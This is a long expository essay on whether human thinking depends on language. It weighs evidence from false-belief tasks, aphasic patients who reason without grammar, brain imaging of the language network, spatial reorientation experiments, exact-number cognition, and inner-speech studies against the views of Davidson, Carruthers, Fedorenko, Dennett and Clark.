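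Experimenters have also tried to keep healthy adults from using language during the task by having them shadow speech, which means repeating it aloud as they hear it through headphones. In 2007 Ashley Newton and Jill de Villiers showed adults silent films whose endings either fitted or didn't fit a character's belief. People who were shadowing speech did badly when the belief was false, but not when it was true. People who were tapping out a rhythm did well with both. This looked like evidence that adults still use language to reason about false beliefs.

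Two later experiments did not support this. Baudouin Forgeot d'Arc and Franck Ramus (2011) showed 58 adults silent cartoons, some about beliefs and others about goals or physical causes. Repeating speech made people somewhat worse at all of them, but the effect was no larger for the cartoons about beliefs, and people could still attribute false beliefs. James Dungan and Rebecca Saxe (2012) suspected that Newton and de Villiers's tapping task had been easier than repeating speech. When they made the two tasks equally demanding on spatial working memory, people did equally well on false beliefs while doing either one.

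Carruthers gives another reason why failure under shadowing may not show that language is necessary. He thinks people routinely use language to reason about minds, even when they could manage without it, so they might fail because shadowing disrupts this habit. Success is easier to interpret, because someone who correctly judges what a character falsely believes while repeating a stream of speech is unlikely to be forming a sentence about that belief at the same time. Shadowing might still leave some unconscious grammatical processing intact.

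### What language contributes

The adult evidence counts against the reasoning account, at least for simple contents such as where a marble is. It does not count against Carruthers's weaker claim, because nobody in these experiments had to attribute a thought that itself depends on language. It does not count against the emergence account either, because Varley's patients and PH had used language for decades before their brain damage and could have learned about beliefs in that time.

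There is good evidence that language matters for children's understanding of false beliefs. It comes from training experiments as well as correlations, and it holds for deaf children on tasks with almost no words. The evidence that complement clauses matter is weaker. They give children useful practice with false contents, but children can also improve through other conversation, and Cantonese-speaking children don't seem to need to master the construction first. Thought bubbles may give similar practice in pictures, since they show a false content as somebody's thought. In a study by Wellman and Peterson, deaf children's scores on false-belief tasks rose from 1.2 to 2.1 out of 3 after six weeks of training with thought bubbles, which also involved a lot of talk, while the scores of children without the training hardly changed.

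It is harder to say whether conversation gives children the idea of a false belief or makes them better at using an idea they already have. Meristo and Surian say that hearing people disagree might teach a child that people can see the same thing differently and that some of them are wrong. Or talking about what people think might give her practice in noticing, remembering and applying what she could in principle have worked out anyway. Where the apes looked and how well the deaf children explained themselves are evidence that conversation provides practice. The homesigners are evidence that it provides the idea itself, because thirty years of dealing with other people seems like enough practice. Deafness can also have causes in the brain that affect more than hearing, and Meristo and Surian note that no study has separated these from the effects of missing conversation. The success of native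 signers, however, suggests that these causes are not the main explanation.

Either answer is a problem for Davidson. If people can come to understand false beliefs without language, he was wrong that the concept of belief requires language. If they can't, the homesigners may lack that concept, though they plainly have beliefs. Each thought there were four cookies on the plate, found out there weren't, and changed their choice. A follower of Davidson could count the homesigners as speakers, since gesture systems like theirs have some of the structure of a language, but would then have to explain how they learned to interpret others without learning that others can be wrong.

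## How much thinking survives the loss of language?

The patients who passed false-belief tasks without grammar could also do much else. Fedorenko and colleagues use cases like theirs to argue for the communicative view. If some kind of thinking uses language, they reason, people who lose their language should lose that kind of thinking too, and language areas should be active in healthy people whenever they think in that way. Fedorenko and colleagues conclude that neither prediction has held for any kind of thinking tested so far.

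### Finding the language areas

To check the second prediction, researchers first have to find the language areas. They use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks neural activity through changes in blood oxygen. A volunteer in the scanner reads sentences and, for comparison, strings of made-up words such as "blunker" and "stowlaf". The areas that respond more to the sentences are that person's language network. They lie mostly in the frontal and temporal lobes of the left hemisphere, but their exact location varies from person to person, so researchers locate them in each volunteer before measuring how they respond to other tasks, such as arithmetic.

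The brain's language network responds to speech, writing and signing, and is also active when people produce language. It responds more to sentences than to lists of unconnected words, and more to real words than to made-up ones, which suggests that it handles both grammar and word meaning. If people think in a natural language, this network is the obvious place to look for that activity.

Earlier researchers often looked in Broca's area instead. Many textbooks still say that Broca's area produces language and Wernicke's area understands it. According to Fedorenko and colleagues, the areas that Broca and Wernicke discovered plan the movements of speech and recognise its sounds, and neither is sensitive to meaning. Areas that process meaning are close by, as are areas that respond to almost any difficult task. An experimenter who defines Broca's area by anatomy may therefore find it active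 during a calculation and mistake a neighbouring area's activity for language processing.

### Arithmetic, causes and events

By 2005, several imaging studies had reported activity in Broca's area during mathematical tasks, and some researchers thought that people use grammar to help them calculate. Varley, Klessinger and colleagues (2005), in *Agrammatic but numerate*, tested this idea on three men with extensive left-hemisphere damage. Their scores, converted here to percentages, show which abilities each man had lost.

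| Test | Chance | S.A. | S.O. | P.R. |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching a spoken word to a picture | 25% | 91% | 92% | 91% |
| Naming a picture aloud | – | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| Matching a spoken sentence to a picture | 50% | 49% | 32% | 38% |
| Judging whether a written sentence is grammatical | 50% | 65% | 88% | 53% |
| Labelling a quantity with a written number word | – | 71% | 14% | 19% |
| Labelling a quantity with digits | – | 100% | 100% | 100% |

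The sentences in the third row were reversible, such as "The man killed the lion" and "The lion killed the man", so the men could not rely on the words alone. Arithmetic poses a similar problem, because 59 − 13 and 13 − 59 contain the same numbers in different roles. All three men could tell such sums apart, and they could also work out expressions with brackets inside brackets. P.R., for example, solved 50 − ((4 + 7) × 4) (Adams 2020, *Global aphasia and the language of thought*). Varley and colleagues conclude that all three men retained all the basic procedures of calculation.

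The men also don't seem to have depended on number words. S.O. could always label a quantity with digits, but rarely with a written word. Digits are symbols too, but they belong to mathematics and have their own rules.

The table also shows that these men still understood most single words, although they had lost grammar and could name almost nothing aloud. The study is therefore good evidence against the claim that adults calculate with the grammar of their language, but weaker evidence against the claim that reasoning depends on word meanings.

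Varley and Michael Siegal had already studied S.A., a retired police officer, in 2000. In a test of causal reasoning, they showed him a picture of an event, such as a car that had crashed into a tree, and he had to point to its likely cause. For the crash, the choices were an alcoholic drink (the right answer), a helicopter and an axe. They also gave him a standard intelligence test in which he had to arrange pictures into a sensible story. Adams reports that S.A. scored at the 84th percentile on it, and that a second agrammatic man, M.R., scored at the 64th.

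Adams takes these cases as evidence for Fodor's language of thought. They support Fodor's claim that the medium of thought is not English, but they don't show that it is made of sentences of any kind, since S.A. might have worked out the story by imagining the scenes.

The evidence is more mixed for judgements about events. In 2021 Anna Ivanova and colleagues scanned the brains of healthy people as they judged drawings of events. The language network responded to the drawings, though less than it did to sentences describing the same events. But people with severe aphasia did as well as healthy people on a similar task without words. So the network takes part in this kind of thinking but isn't necessary for it. It may respond because healthy people tend to put what they see into words. Activity in the network therefore can't by itself show that a task needs language. Fedorenko and colleagues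 cite this study when they call the network "largely 'silent'" during all the kinds of thought tested, which overstates what the study found.

### Logical reasoning

Until recently there was little evidence on whether logic requires language. In 2009 Martin Monti, Lawrence Parsons and Daniel Osherson scanned people's brains while they judged either whether a conclusion followed from a premise or whether two sentences described the same people in the same roles. The two tasks mostly activated different areas, and Fedorenko and colleagues count this as evidence that logic does not require language. But the sentence task was hard, and hard tasks also activate areas that are not specific to language, so it is unclear whether the comparison separated logic from language.

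Fedorenko's own group made that criticism when it returned to the question. Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence from formal logical reasoning reveals that the language of thought is not natural language*, located the language network in 29 adults, most of whom did only some of the reasoning tasks. Seventeen of them tried to discover the rule that turns one list of numbers into another, such as "reverse the list" or "add 2 to every number". After eight attempts, the researchers showed them the rule, and they only had to apply it. Subtracting the brain's response in the second stage from its response in the first leaves the part due to finding the rule.

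In another task, 23 people judged whether the conclusions of syllogisms followed from their premises. In an easy one, the premises were that if a block is large, it is not yellow, and that the block is large. The conclusion was that the block is not yellow. In the harder ones, the second premise was that the block is yellow, and the conclusion was that it is not large. Half of the problems used made-up words ("If the tep is ag"). In the last task, people looked for the odd one out among four geometric patterns.

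| Comparison | Difference in the language network (% signal change) | Other areas that responded more |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences and made-up words | 1.55 | – |
| Finding a rule and applying it | 0.26 | Multiple demand network |
| Harder and easier syllogisms | −0.04 | Frontal and parietal areas outside both networks |
| Harder and easier patterns | 0.15 | Multiple demand network |

Only the first two differences were statistically reliable. The multiple demand network is a set of areas on both sides of the brain that become active during many kinds of difficult tasks. Harder syllogisms did not engage it, which suggests that people do not reason about everything with one general system. A newer preprint from the group, *A human brain network specialized for abstract formal reasoning*, is about the areas that did respond.

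Kean and colleagues also tested two men with profound aphasia, S.A. (by then 78) and G.S. (50). Both did little or no better than guessing on tests of grammar, and could not reliably tell who splashed whom in "The diver splashed the dolphin". S.A. found 19 of 25 rules and G.S. 39 of 40, and neither differed reliably from healthy people of similar age. G.S. drew diagrams to show some of the rules. On a pattern-completion test, they scored 25 and 26 out of 30, about two standard deviations above the average for their ages.

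The result for syllogisms is less decisive than it looks in the table. Easy and hard syllogisms both produced a strong response in the language network, about as strong as ordinary sentences did. Kean and colleagues expected this, because people have to read the problem before they can solve it. But subtracting the response to easy problems from the response to hard ones removes anything the two have in common. If people used sentence structure to hold "if the block is large, then it is not yellow" in mind for both, the comparison would not reveal it. *Seeing inferences*, a 2023 paper on deduction without words, notes that the left inferior frontal gyrus, where Broca's area lies, is active when people grasp the logical form of spoken or written premises, but warns that finding two functions in the same place proves little.

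The patterns and the tests given to S.A. and G.S. avoid this difficulty because they contain no sentences. However, those tests require people to guess rules as well as deduce what follows from them, and the two men could not take the syllogism test. The evidence that inductive reasoning survives the loss of grammar is therefore stronger than the evidence that deduction alone does.

### Fluent language and poor reasoning

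Fedorenko and colleagues also argue that language is not sufficient for thought. Williams syndrome is a genetic condition that causes intellectual disability but largely spares the ability to understand words and build sentences. They say the same of Down syndrome, although many people with it have considerable trouble with grammar. Schizophrenia can disturb reasoning but leave language intact. Perhaps the clearest cases are adults who have trouble solving problems after a brain injury but keep full command of their language. Damage to the multiple demand network, for instance, reduces the ability to solve unfamiliar problems.

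These cases show that fluent language doesn't guarantee good reasoning, but not that someone can have a language without having propositional thoughts. A woman whose injury left her unable to plan a journey may still believe that the train is late and say so. The cases are therefore compatible with Davidson's view that speaking and interpreting a language is enough for having beliefs.

### Is language shaped for communication?

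Fedorenko and colleagues also draw support for the communicative view from languages themselves, which they argue have the features one would expect of an efficient code. Common words tend to be short. Words for relatives are few enough to learn but precise enough to be useful. Words that belong together in a sentence, such as "five" and "apples" in "Lana ate five apples", tend to be near each other, which makes the sentence easier to produce and understand. In a study of 37 languages, such words were closer together than they would be in a random order.

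Noam Chomsky argues that language was not designed for communication, because a system designed for that purpose would avoid ambiguity. Fedorenko and colleagues reply that ambiguity helps communication, because speakers can reuse short words and leave listeners to work out the meaning from context. They add that ambiguity would be odd in a medium of thought, since our thoughts do not seem ambiguous to us. Someone who silently thinks "bank" usually knows whether she means a riverbank or a financial institution.

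That is a good argument against the view that all thoughts are sentences of English. The other findings are weaker evidence about thinking. People could reason in languages whose form comes from conversation, and short distances between related words would also help someone who was thinking in sentences. Fedorenko and colleagues acknowledge that other accounts could explain some of these features.

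### What the patients may have kept

S.A. and the others are unusual, because strokes that damage language often damage arithmetic too. Earlier studies consistently found the worst problems with numbers in people with global aphasia, the most severe form (Duricy, Durisko and Fiez, 2025, *Lesion-symptom mapping reveals differential relationships between language and precise versus approximate numeracy*). According to *Evaluation of the SWAN Game-Based Approach to Re-Building Numeracy Skills in Aphasia* (2026), a high proportion of people with aphasia may have substantial difficulty with numbers.

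In *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia* (2015), Juliana Baldo and colleagues gave patients a card-sorting test that required them to discover a rule and then notice when it changed. Seventy per cent of the patients completed at least two of the six stages, but nobody with severely impaired comprehension did. Many agrammatic patients did well on this test and on picture arrangement, provided that they still understood words. Baldo and colleagues agree that reasoning is independent of grammar but doubt that it is independent of the rest of language.

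Kean and colleagues reply that the language areas are close to areas that support reasoning, so a stroke can easily damage both. One patient who reasons well after losing an ability is therefore better evidence than many who have lost both that ability and their reasoning. This principle is sound, and damage to neighboring areas could explain the correlations. But Baldo's point is about word meaning, and the three men who could calculate had kept most of their comprehension of single words. A patient who understood no words but could still sort the cards would answer her, and she found no such patient.

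Another objection comes from generative linguistics, the tradition Chomsky founded. Watumull (2024), in *Language Is a "Quite Useless" Tool*, complains that Fedorenko and colleagues never define language or thought. But they define language as the representations and computations that let people produce and interpret structured sequences of words, and thought as knowledge of the world and reasoning with it.

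Watumull's more serious objection is that aphasia affects the use of language and not the underlying knowledge of it, which linguists call competence. He points out that some people speak normally but cannot read, and nobody infers from this that humans evolved a separate faculty of reading. Likewise, S.A. might still have the system that builds one structure inside another, and use it for brackets, even though he could no longer connect it to words. S.O.'s scores make this somewhat plausible, because he judged the grammar of written sentences correctly 88% of the time even though he couldn't work out who had killed whom. But S.A. and P.R. did not do reliably better than chance on the grammar test, and they could still calculate.

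A defender could say that this test, too, measures only the use of the knowledge. It would then be hard to see what a patient could do, or fail to do, that would count against the view. Watumull comes close to accepting this when he writes that no experiment could falsify what introspection tells us about how closely creating a thought is connected to putting it into words. He also uses "language" in an unusual sense, to mean a general system for building structures out of words, musical notes or numbers, which he describes as effectively a language of thought. Nobody learns such a system from other speakers, so Fodor could accept much of what Watumull says about it and still hold that people don't think in English.

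*Neural basis of linguistic factors involved in thought*, a 2025 imaging study of native signers, treats linguistic processes as part of the picture arrangement test, even though the test has no words, because people have to understand and construct a story. If that is right, S.A.'s high score is hard to explain, unless these processes do not need the grammar he had lost.

Language may also have shaped how these patients reasoned before they lost it. Varley and Siegal allowed for this, writing that grammar "may play a vital role in configuring cognitive processes" that can later operate without it. Fedorenko and colleagues reply that in young children the language network is already distinct from the areas that support reasoning. They add that deaf children who grow up with little or no language can still learn mathematics and reason about causes and relations, although they develop some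 of these abilities more slowly.

The evidence from deaf children is the better reply, because they had not learned a language and then lost it. The imaging evidence shows only that the network is specialised by about the age of four, when children have been talking for years. Fedorenko and colleagues say that nobody knows how the network changes between six months and three years, when children are learning their first words and sentences and any help that language gives to reasoning would presumably begin.

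Davidson's supporters can instead argue that these patients never lost the ability to interpret others. In 2011 Roel Willems, Varley and others had an aphasic man, S.T., play a game on a grid of nine squares. One player knew where both players' tokens had to end up and could tell the other only by moving his own token. S.T. succeeded on 80% of trials when sending the message and 79% when receiving it. If inventing and reading such signals counts as having a language, S.T. still had one, but "language" would then no longer mean the kind of thing a stroke had taken from him.

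### What a scan can miss

fMRI records slow changes in blood flow, so it could miss a brief contribution from language, as Kean and colleagues accept. Electrodes inside the brain might detect one. A real difference also might not show up as statistically reliable, especially in a study of 17 people.

Critics have also questioned where the network's boundaries lie. EvLab, Fedorenko's laboratory, has published a reply to one commentary, "Language is widely distributed throughout the brain". If language extends well beyond the areas that respond more to sentences than to made-up words, then inactivity in those areas says less about whether people are using it. The patients' results don't depend on where researchers draw the boundary. Magnetic stimulation, which briefly disturbs an area in a healthy brain, provides another check. Kean and colleagues cite a stimulation study, *Dissociating Language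 and Thought in Human Reasoning* (2023), as agreeing with the partial separation of logic and language that Monti's team had found in brain scans.

Introspection can't settle whether people think in language. Many people say that they think in words, which seems to conflict with this evidence, but hearing a sentence in one's head doesn't show that the reasoning took place in it. Fedorenko and colleagues point out that not everyone reports an inner voice, so it can't be essential for thinking. Watumull answers that people may think in language without hearing it, and he is right that introspection can't rule that out.

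Sorting patterns and adding fractions may be the wrong tasks for testing Carruthers's proposal that sentences join the results of separate conceptual faculties. His proposal is about thoughts such as where a toy is in relation to a short blue wall. Fedorenko and colleagues believe that the evidence from aphasia counts against this proposal as well, and they cite a study of patients who had to find their bearings in a room. They accept that someone may still find a task that engages the language areas and that people with aphasia cannot do.

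## Does language carry some kinds of human thought?

The intermediate positions differ over which kind of thinking language carries, so each needs its own test. Carruthers's main evidence comes from experiments in a rectangular room with one blue wall. Other researchers have studied thinking about large exact numbers, or the conscious thinking that many people seem to do in words.

### How a sentence could join two thoughts

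Carruthers assumes that the mind contains conceptual modules, though many cognitive scientists dispute this. Each module deals with one subject, such as geometry, solid objects or other minds, and works largely on its own. He thinks rats have modules too. A rat's modules deliver beliefs to a simple system for deciding what to do, which takes the strongest current desire and looks for a belief of the form "if I do X, I will get Y". This system can act on a belief from any module, but it can't combine beliefs from two modules into a new belief.

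People plainly can combine thoughts from different modules, and Carruthers thinks the language faculty was well placed to take on this role. It already received thoughts from every module, because people can talk about the subjects each one handles. Once two of those thoughts had been put into sentences, the language faculty could merge them if they were about the same thing. Phrases such as "the wall" pick out something the person sees or remembers, which makes it possible to match sentences about the same thing.

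The merged sentence can then start further thinking. If the woman looking for the toy says it silently to herself, her language faculty processes it much as it would someone else's remark. Listeners usually build a mental model, a picture-like representation of the situation a speaker describes. Her modules evolved to deal with what she perceives, so they can also work on the model, each producing conclusions about its own subject. Those conclusions can go into new sentences. Carruthers suggests that this cycle is a main source of human flexibility, though he admits he can't explain how people come up with useful questions to ask themselves.

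A visual image can also show a wall that is both short and blue, so Carruthers needs to explain why a sentence is necessary. He answers that vision only sends information to the conceptual modules, whereas language also receives information from them. This is hard to reconcile with his account of imagination, in which a thought about the letter A can travel back through the visual system and produce an image of the letter. If thoughts can produce images, several modules might contribute to one image. He suggests that such images always derive from a sentence, but offers no evidence.

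Carruthers also draws on the archaeologist Steven Mithen, who argued in 1996 that early humans knew a great deal about both stone and animals but never combined the two kinds of knowledge. For example, Mithen said they made no special weapons for particular prey and no tools from bone or antler. He argued that such combinations appeared only with modern humans, which is about when Carruthers thinks language appeared. Part of this argument is now out of date, because in 2025 archaeologists reported that early humans at Olduvai Gorge in Tanzania were regularly shaping elephant and hippopotamus bones into tools 1.5 million years ago.

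### The room with one blue wall

The experiments with rooms began with rats. In 1986 Ken Cheng let rats find food in a rectangular box, took them out, turned them around until they were disoriented, and put them back with the food buried. In a rectangle, if the correct corner has a long wall on its left and a short wall on its right, so does the corner diagonally opposite. The rats could have told the two corners apart by the brightness of the walls or by strong smells in the corners, but they dug equally often in both.

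Linda Hermer and Elizabeth Spelke found the same pattern in children of 18 to 24 months. A child watched someone hide a toy in a corner, and a parent then lifted the child and turned slowly with the child's eyes covered. Even when one wall was bright blue, the children searched the correct corner and the one diagonally opposite equally often, whereas adults went to the correct corner.

Hermer-Vazquez, Spelke and Katsnelson (1999), in *Sources of Flexibility in Human Cognition*, describe earlier work that linked this change to language. Children began to find objects to the left or right of a coloured wall at about six, when many also began to use the words "left" and "right" spontaneously. Among five- to seven-year-olds, the children who succeeded were the ones who produced phrases such as "left of the orange one". Vocabulary size, nonverbal intelligence and understanding of spatial words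 did not predict success.

That correlation could have many causes, so Hermer-Vazquez and colleagues tried to stop adults from using language. Sixteen students repeated newspaper articles aloud as they heard them, while an experimenter hid some keys and had the students turn around at least ten times with their eyes closed. The students then chose mainly between the correct corner and its twin, as the toddlers had. When they no longer had to repeat speech, they usually chose the correct corner.

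To test whether any demanding task would have this effect, another 16 students clapped out a constantly changing rhythm instead. They mostly found the right corner. Following a rhythm was no easier than repeating speech, since it slowed other volunteers at least as much when they had to spot a letter L among Ts.

A third experiment tested whether people who were repeating speech had failed to notice the blue wall. The experimenters hid a sticker directly behind either the blue or the white wall, then carried both walls out of the room. Twelve people, still repeating speech, reliably picked the right wall. So people repeating speech could remember a colour, and the earlier experiments showed that they could use the shape of a room, but they seemed unable to combine the two. Some people in the earlier experiments said they had noticed the blue wall and tried to use it, but couldn't.

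These experiments are the best evidence for Carruthers's hypothesis. However, clapping also reduced people's accuracy, though less than repeating speech did, so some of the interference was not verbal.

### Larger rooms and clearer instructions

The students in the first experiment had heard only that they would see "something happening" and should try to notice it. Ratliff and Newcombe (2005), in *Human Spatial Reorientation using Dual Task Paradigms*, repeated the experiment with the same vague instructions and also with clear ones. The group given clear instructions knew they would have to find a hidden object and had one practice trial. A third group heard the vague instructions but did a spatial task instead of repeating speech. They pictured a block letter and, for each corner, answered "yes" or "no" to a question such as whether it was at the very top or bottom.

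Someone who uses only the shape of the room should find the keys about half the time. When people were given vague instructions and had to repeat speech, they found the keys on 67% of trials, which was worse than without a second task but better than shape alone would allow. With clear instructions the figure was over 80%, and repeating speech made no reliable difference. The people picturing letters scored 52%, about what they would have scored if they had ignored the blue wall. Their answers took only one word each, so the language they used is unlikely to have interfered more than repeating a newspaper article.

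In their fuller paper, *Is language necessary for human spatial reorientation?* (2008), Ratliff and Newcombe add that neither task stopped people from using the coloured wall in a larger room. They propose that people weigh the room's shape and the wall's colour according to how reliable and noticeable each seems. In a small room the shape is easy to take in, and someone who is busy and doesn't know what the test is about may rely on it alone.

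Rosemary Varley and others then compared the effects of repeating different kinds of speech. If sentences do the joining, repeating prose should do more harm than repeating nonsense syllables, which have neither grammar nor meaning. In *Linguistic Processes in Visuospatial Representation*, Bek, Blades and colleagues (2009) tested 24 people and found that prose did no more harm; people did slightly worse with the syllables. They also point out that scores in both conditions were well above the 25% expected from random choices, but this is weaker evidence, since people using shape alone should score 50%. A later paper from the same group, *Dual-Task Interference in Spatial Reorientation*, reports that repeating speech disrupted people only when the instructions were unclear and there were visual distractions.

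Other species can find the right corner too, including chicks, pigeons, fish and rhesus monkeys. Carruthers replies that they may use the two kinds of information in sequence. A monkey could first turn towards the blue wall and then go to the corner on its left, without having a thought that combines colour and direction. That may be true, but it weakens his own evidence, because a student could find the corner in the same two steps. Success in the room therefore doesn't show that the student has combined colour and direction. A commentary published with Carruthers's article, *The spatial reorientation data do not support the thesis ...*, goes further and says that the experiments give no reason to accept his view.

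He also had to explain why four-year-olds do better in a room measuring eight feet by twelve than in one measuring four by six. He suggested that they were just starting to master the necessary phrases, and that having to walk to a corner in the larger room gave them time and a reason to think. This might explain the four-year-olds' results, but according to Ratliff and Newcombe, children between 17 and 24 months also use the coloured wall in the larger room, years before they can say "left of the blue wall".

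The patients whom Fedorenko and colleagues cite are evidence against any claim that adults need language to combine a landmark with the shape of a room. In 2010 Judith Bek, Varley and others reported that people with severe aphasia could still use the two together. If the sentence is itself the thought, these patients should have failed to do so, as Cheng's rats did.

Language may still help people to develop the skill. Pyers, Shusterman and colleagues (2010), in *Evidence from an emerging sign language reveals that language supports spatial cognition*, tested the two cohorts of Nicaraguan signers on finding hidden objects. The older cohort describes left and right less consistently. In Medical Xpress' *Researchers Find Language Helps People Solve Spatial Problems* (2010), Pyers says that the younger signers did as well as an average college student, while the older ones did worse, but better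 than children. She concludes that language helps people to solve spatial problems. The results support "helps" rather than a stronger claim, because the older signers didn't search by shape alone.

Language seems to help while people are learning to combine colour with direction, but adults do not need it to do so. The experiments cover only these two domains, so even a clear success would have left most of Carruthers's general claim untested. He has since moved away from that claim. In *The Centered Mind* (2015) he argues that conscious reflection depends on working memory, which other animals share and which holds many kinds of images, including inner speech. Sentences therefore no longer have a unique role in his account of how people combine different subjects.

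### Exact numbers

Infants and many animals have a rough sense of quantity, and monkeys and infants can also keep exact track of up to about four things. Neither ability would let anyone think that there are exactly nine things. Spelke proposes that children get from these abilities to exact large numbers by learning to count in words.

With Sanna Tsivkin, she tested whether adults still use those words to think about numbers. As Carruthers describes their three experiments, college students who spoke Russian and English learned new arithmetical operations, equations, and facts about history and geography. They learned some items in each language, then answered questions in both. They retrieved exact numbers more effectively in the language they had learned them in. The language made no difference for approximate numbers or for facts without numbers.

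That contrast makes it unlikely that the effort of changing languages alone explains the result. The students could still answer in the other language, but less efficiently. Many people remember the multiplication table as a series of phrases, and the same may be true of other memorised sums. The result therefore suggests that people often store exact numerical facts in words. It doesn't suggest that they need words to think about exact numbers. The aphasic man S.O., for example, could still calculate although he could rarely find the right number word.

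To test whether people need number words at all, researchers have worked with the Pirahã, a people of the Brazilian Amazon whose language has no words for exact numbers. Peter Gordon reported in 2004 that Pirahã adults made more errors in matching sets of objects as the sets grew beyond two or three. Michael Frank and colleagues, including Fedorenko, found in 2008 that Pirahã participants did well when they could put one balloon beside each spool of thread, but made mistakes when the experimenter hid the spools or dropped nuts into a can one by one. Frank's team concluded that the Pirahã can recognise when two sets match exactly, and that number words are a technology for remembering a quantity and comparing it with others later. But Caleb Everett and Keren Madora found in 2012 that people in another village made mistakes even when everything stayed in view. Everett and Madora suspected that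 Frank's participants had learned some number words in earlier lessons.

The Pirahã differ from English speakers in many other ways, including schooling and how often they need to count. Frank's group therefore had English speakers do similar tasks while repeating speech, and their errors looked much like those of the Pirahã. Doing an equally difficult task without words, instead of repeating speech, did not have this effect. Adults who know how to count apparently fall back on estimating when they can't use number words.

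Benjamin Pitt, Edward Gibson and Steven Piantadosi (2022) found a better comparison among the Tsimane' of Bolivia, where some adults can count much further than others. They asked thirty adults to match sets of different sizes and worked out where each person stopped matching exactly and began to estimate. That point did not go beyond the highest number the person could count to. People who have more use for numbers may learn more of the words, but a general difference in schooling or attention wouldn't explain why someone who can count to eight would become inexact after eight.

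The Nicaraguan homesigners fit this pattern too. They live among people who count and they handle money, yet Elizabet Spaepen and colleagues (2011) found that four of them could not reliably match sets of more than three objects or hold up the right number of fingers for such sets. But Brian Butterworth and colleagues (2008) found that young Aboriginal children whose languages have few number words did as well as English-speaking Aboriginal children on several tasks, such as putting out one counter for each tap of a stick. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because children of that age are unreliable with larger sets even when they know the number words.

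The claim about number is the best supported of this section's claims about language. People probably need a learned counting system to think about exact numbers above four, but that system need not consist of words. Children in India who have trained with an abacus can calculate by imagining one, and Frank and David Barner found in 2012 that repeating speech while calculating disrupted them only slightly. People usually learn exact numbers through number words, but they can then think about those numbers in another medium.

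### Conscious thought and the inner voice

The psychologist Russell Hurlburt asked volunteers to wear a device that beeped at random and to note what was in their minds at each beep. In his early studies everyone reported some inner speech, on between 7% and 80% of occasions depending on the person. A later study of 30 students found it in about a quarter of the samples, and some of the students never reported it. The students also described "unsymbolised" thinking, in which they had a definite thought without any words or images.

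This shows how often the sentences occur, but not whether any thinking happens in them. Carruthers argues in *Conscious thinking* that if there is any conscious propositional thinking, it must happen in them. His premise is that we know our own conscious thoughts directly, without interpreting ourselves. Suppose that inner speech only expresses thoughts that occurred in some other medium. Then a woman who silently says "the train is late" learns what she thinks by interpreting her words, much as she would learn what a friend thinks. He believes that she also has to interpret herself to recognise thoughts she never puts into words. So either the silent sentence is the thought, or she has no conscious thought that the train is late. He makes an exception for thinking in images, such as working out how to fit awkward boxes into a car, because it isn't fully propositional.

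A sentence can be a thought only if it has the thought's effects by itself. Carruthers's example is "The world is getting warmer, so I must use less fuel", which leads him to walk to work. If his brain first translates the sentence into Mentalese and the Mentalese version leads him to walk, the English sentence only conveyed the thought.

His argument leaves two options, and at the time he thought it somewhat more reasonable to accept that conscious thoughts are sentences. He later chose the other option, and in *The Illusion of Conscious Thought* (2017) he denies that anyone consciously judges or decides anything in the ordinary sense. A person who says to herself "I'll walk" hasn't thereby decided to walk, because the words have an effect only if she understands them as a decision and wants to keep to it. That understanding and that desire are not conscious.

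Keith Frankish builds on this feature of inner speech. A juror may say to herself "the witness is unreliable", decide to accept that sentence, and make it her policy to use it as a premise. If she remembers and follows this policy, she will reason and act as if she believed the sentence. Frankish calls the level of mind that consists of such policies the "supermind". He accepts that it depends on ordinary, non-conscious beliefs and desires, including her desire to stick to her policies, and that these don't need language. His view therefore explains how a sentence can matter to someone's reasoning, but it leaves a whole level of thinking that doesn't use sentences. It is also hard to test, because a person who lacked the sentence might reach the same verdict on the witness through her non-conscious beliefs and desires, and might behave the same way.

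Dennett thinks of the brain as many simple processors working side by side, and holds that language lets people run something like a new program on it, which takes one idea at a time. He calls this the "Joycean machine", after the stream of consciousness in James Joyce's novels. In his story of how it began, our ancestors asked one another for help. One day somebody asked when nobody was there, heard her own question and found she could answer it. Parts of her brain with no direct connection had in effect exchanged information through her mouth and ears. Silent speech came later, and each generation passed on its habits of reasoning along with its words.

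If step-by-step thinking required an inner voice, people with little inner speech should be bad at it. Johanne Nedergaard and Gary Lupyan (2024), who proposed the name "anendophasia" for having no inner speech, compared 46 adults who reported little of it with 47 who reported a lot. Those with little inner speech remembered lists of words less well and had more trouble judging whether the names of two pictures rhymed. But they were just as good at switching between two tasks, even though earlier experiments had found that people switch more slowly when they have to repeat a word aloud. Perhaps people with little inner speech keep track of the tasks in some other way.

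Both groups described their own experience, which people may do inaccurately, and having little inner speech is not the same as having none. In a 2025 commentary on the study, Andreas Lind asked whether anyone has no inner voice at all. Carruthers's 2002 view also leaves room for the reply that silent grammar, without any imagined sound, is enough for thinking in language. The study didn't test long chains of reasoning either, which would be the fairest test of Dennett's view. It does suggest that hearing an inner voice helps with tasks about words, and that in at least some other tasks the voice is present but doesn't help.

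Dennett could also reply that a person might learn to reason in steps by talking and later do so without speech. The patients who discovered rules after losing their grammar could have learned this way, since they had talked for most of their lives. But on this account, language is how people acquire the habit, which brings Dennett's view much closer to Clark's.

### Language as a tool

Clark agrees with the communicative view about single thoughts. He is interested in what people can do once they have put a thought into words and can keep it, look at it again and criticise it. The simplest case is working out a long multiplication on paper. The person never has to hold more than a few digits in mind, because the rest are written down. People can do some of this with inner speech instead of paper.

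Some of Clark's favourite evidence comes from chimpanzees, who have no natural language but can learn symbols. Roger Thompson, David Oden and Sarah Boysen reported in 1997 that chimpanzees who had learned to use plastic tokens for "same" and "different" could match pairs by their relation. Shown two identical cups, they chose a pair of identical shoes rather than a shoe and a lock. Chimpanzees without this training failed. Clark suggests that the tokens made the comparison easier, because an animal that mentally attaches the "same" token to each pair only has to see that the two tokens match.

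In another of Boysen's experiments, a chimpanzee had to point to one of two dishes of sweets. That dish went to another chimpanzee, and the one that pointed got the other dish. The animals kept pointing to the larger amount, so they got the smaller one. When numerals replaced the sweets, those that knew what the numerals meant pointed to the smaller number. They had understood the rule all along, and the numerals let them act on it by keeping the food out of sight.

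Later work suggests that tokens are useful for the first task but not necessary. Some baboons have learned to match relations without tokens after thousands of trials, and in 2015 Anna Smirnova and colleagues reported that two crows did it without any training on relations. The second experiment shows that a symbol can help even when an animal already has the relevant thought.

The evidence mostly concerns children who talk to themselves. They do it more when a task is difficult, and those who do it most tend to do better. This fits Clark's view, although more capable children might also be more talkative. Experiments with adults provide stronger evidence because they interfere with people's use of language. Adults who can't use number words go back to estimating, and they switch between tasks more slowly when they have to repeat a word.

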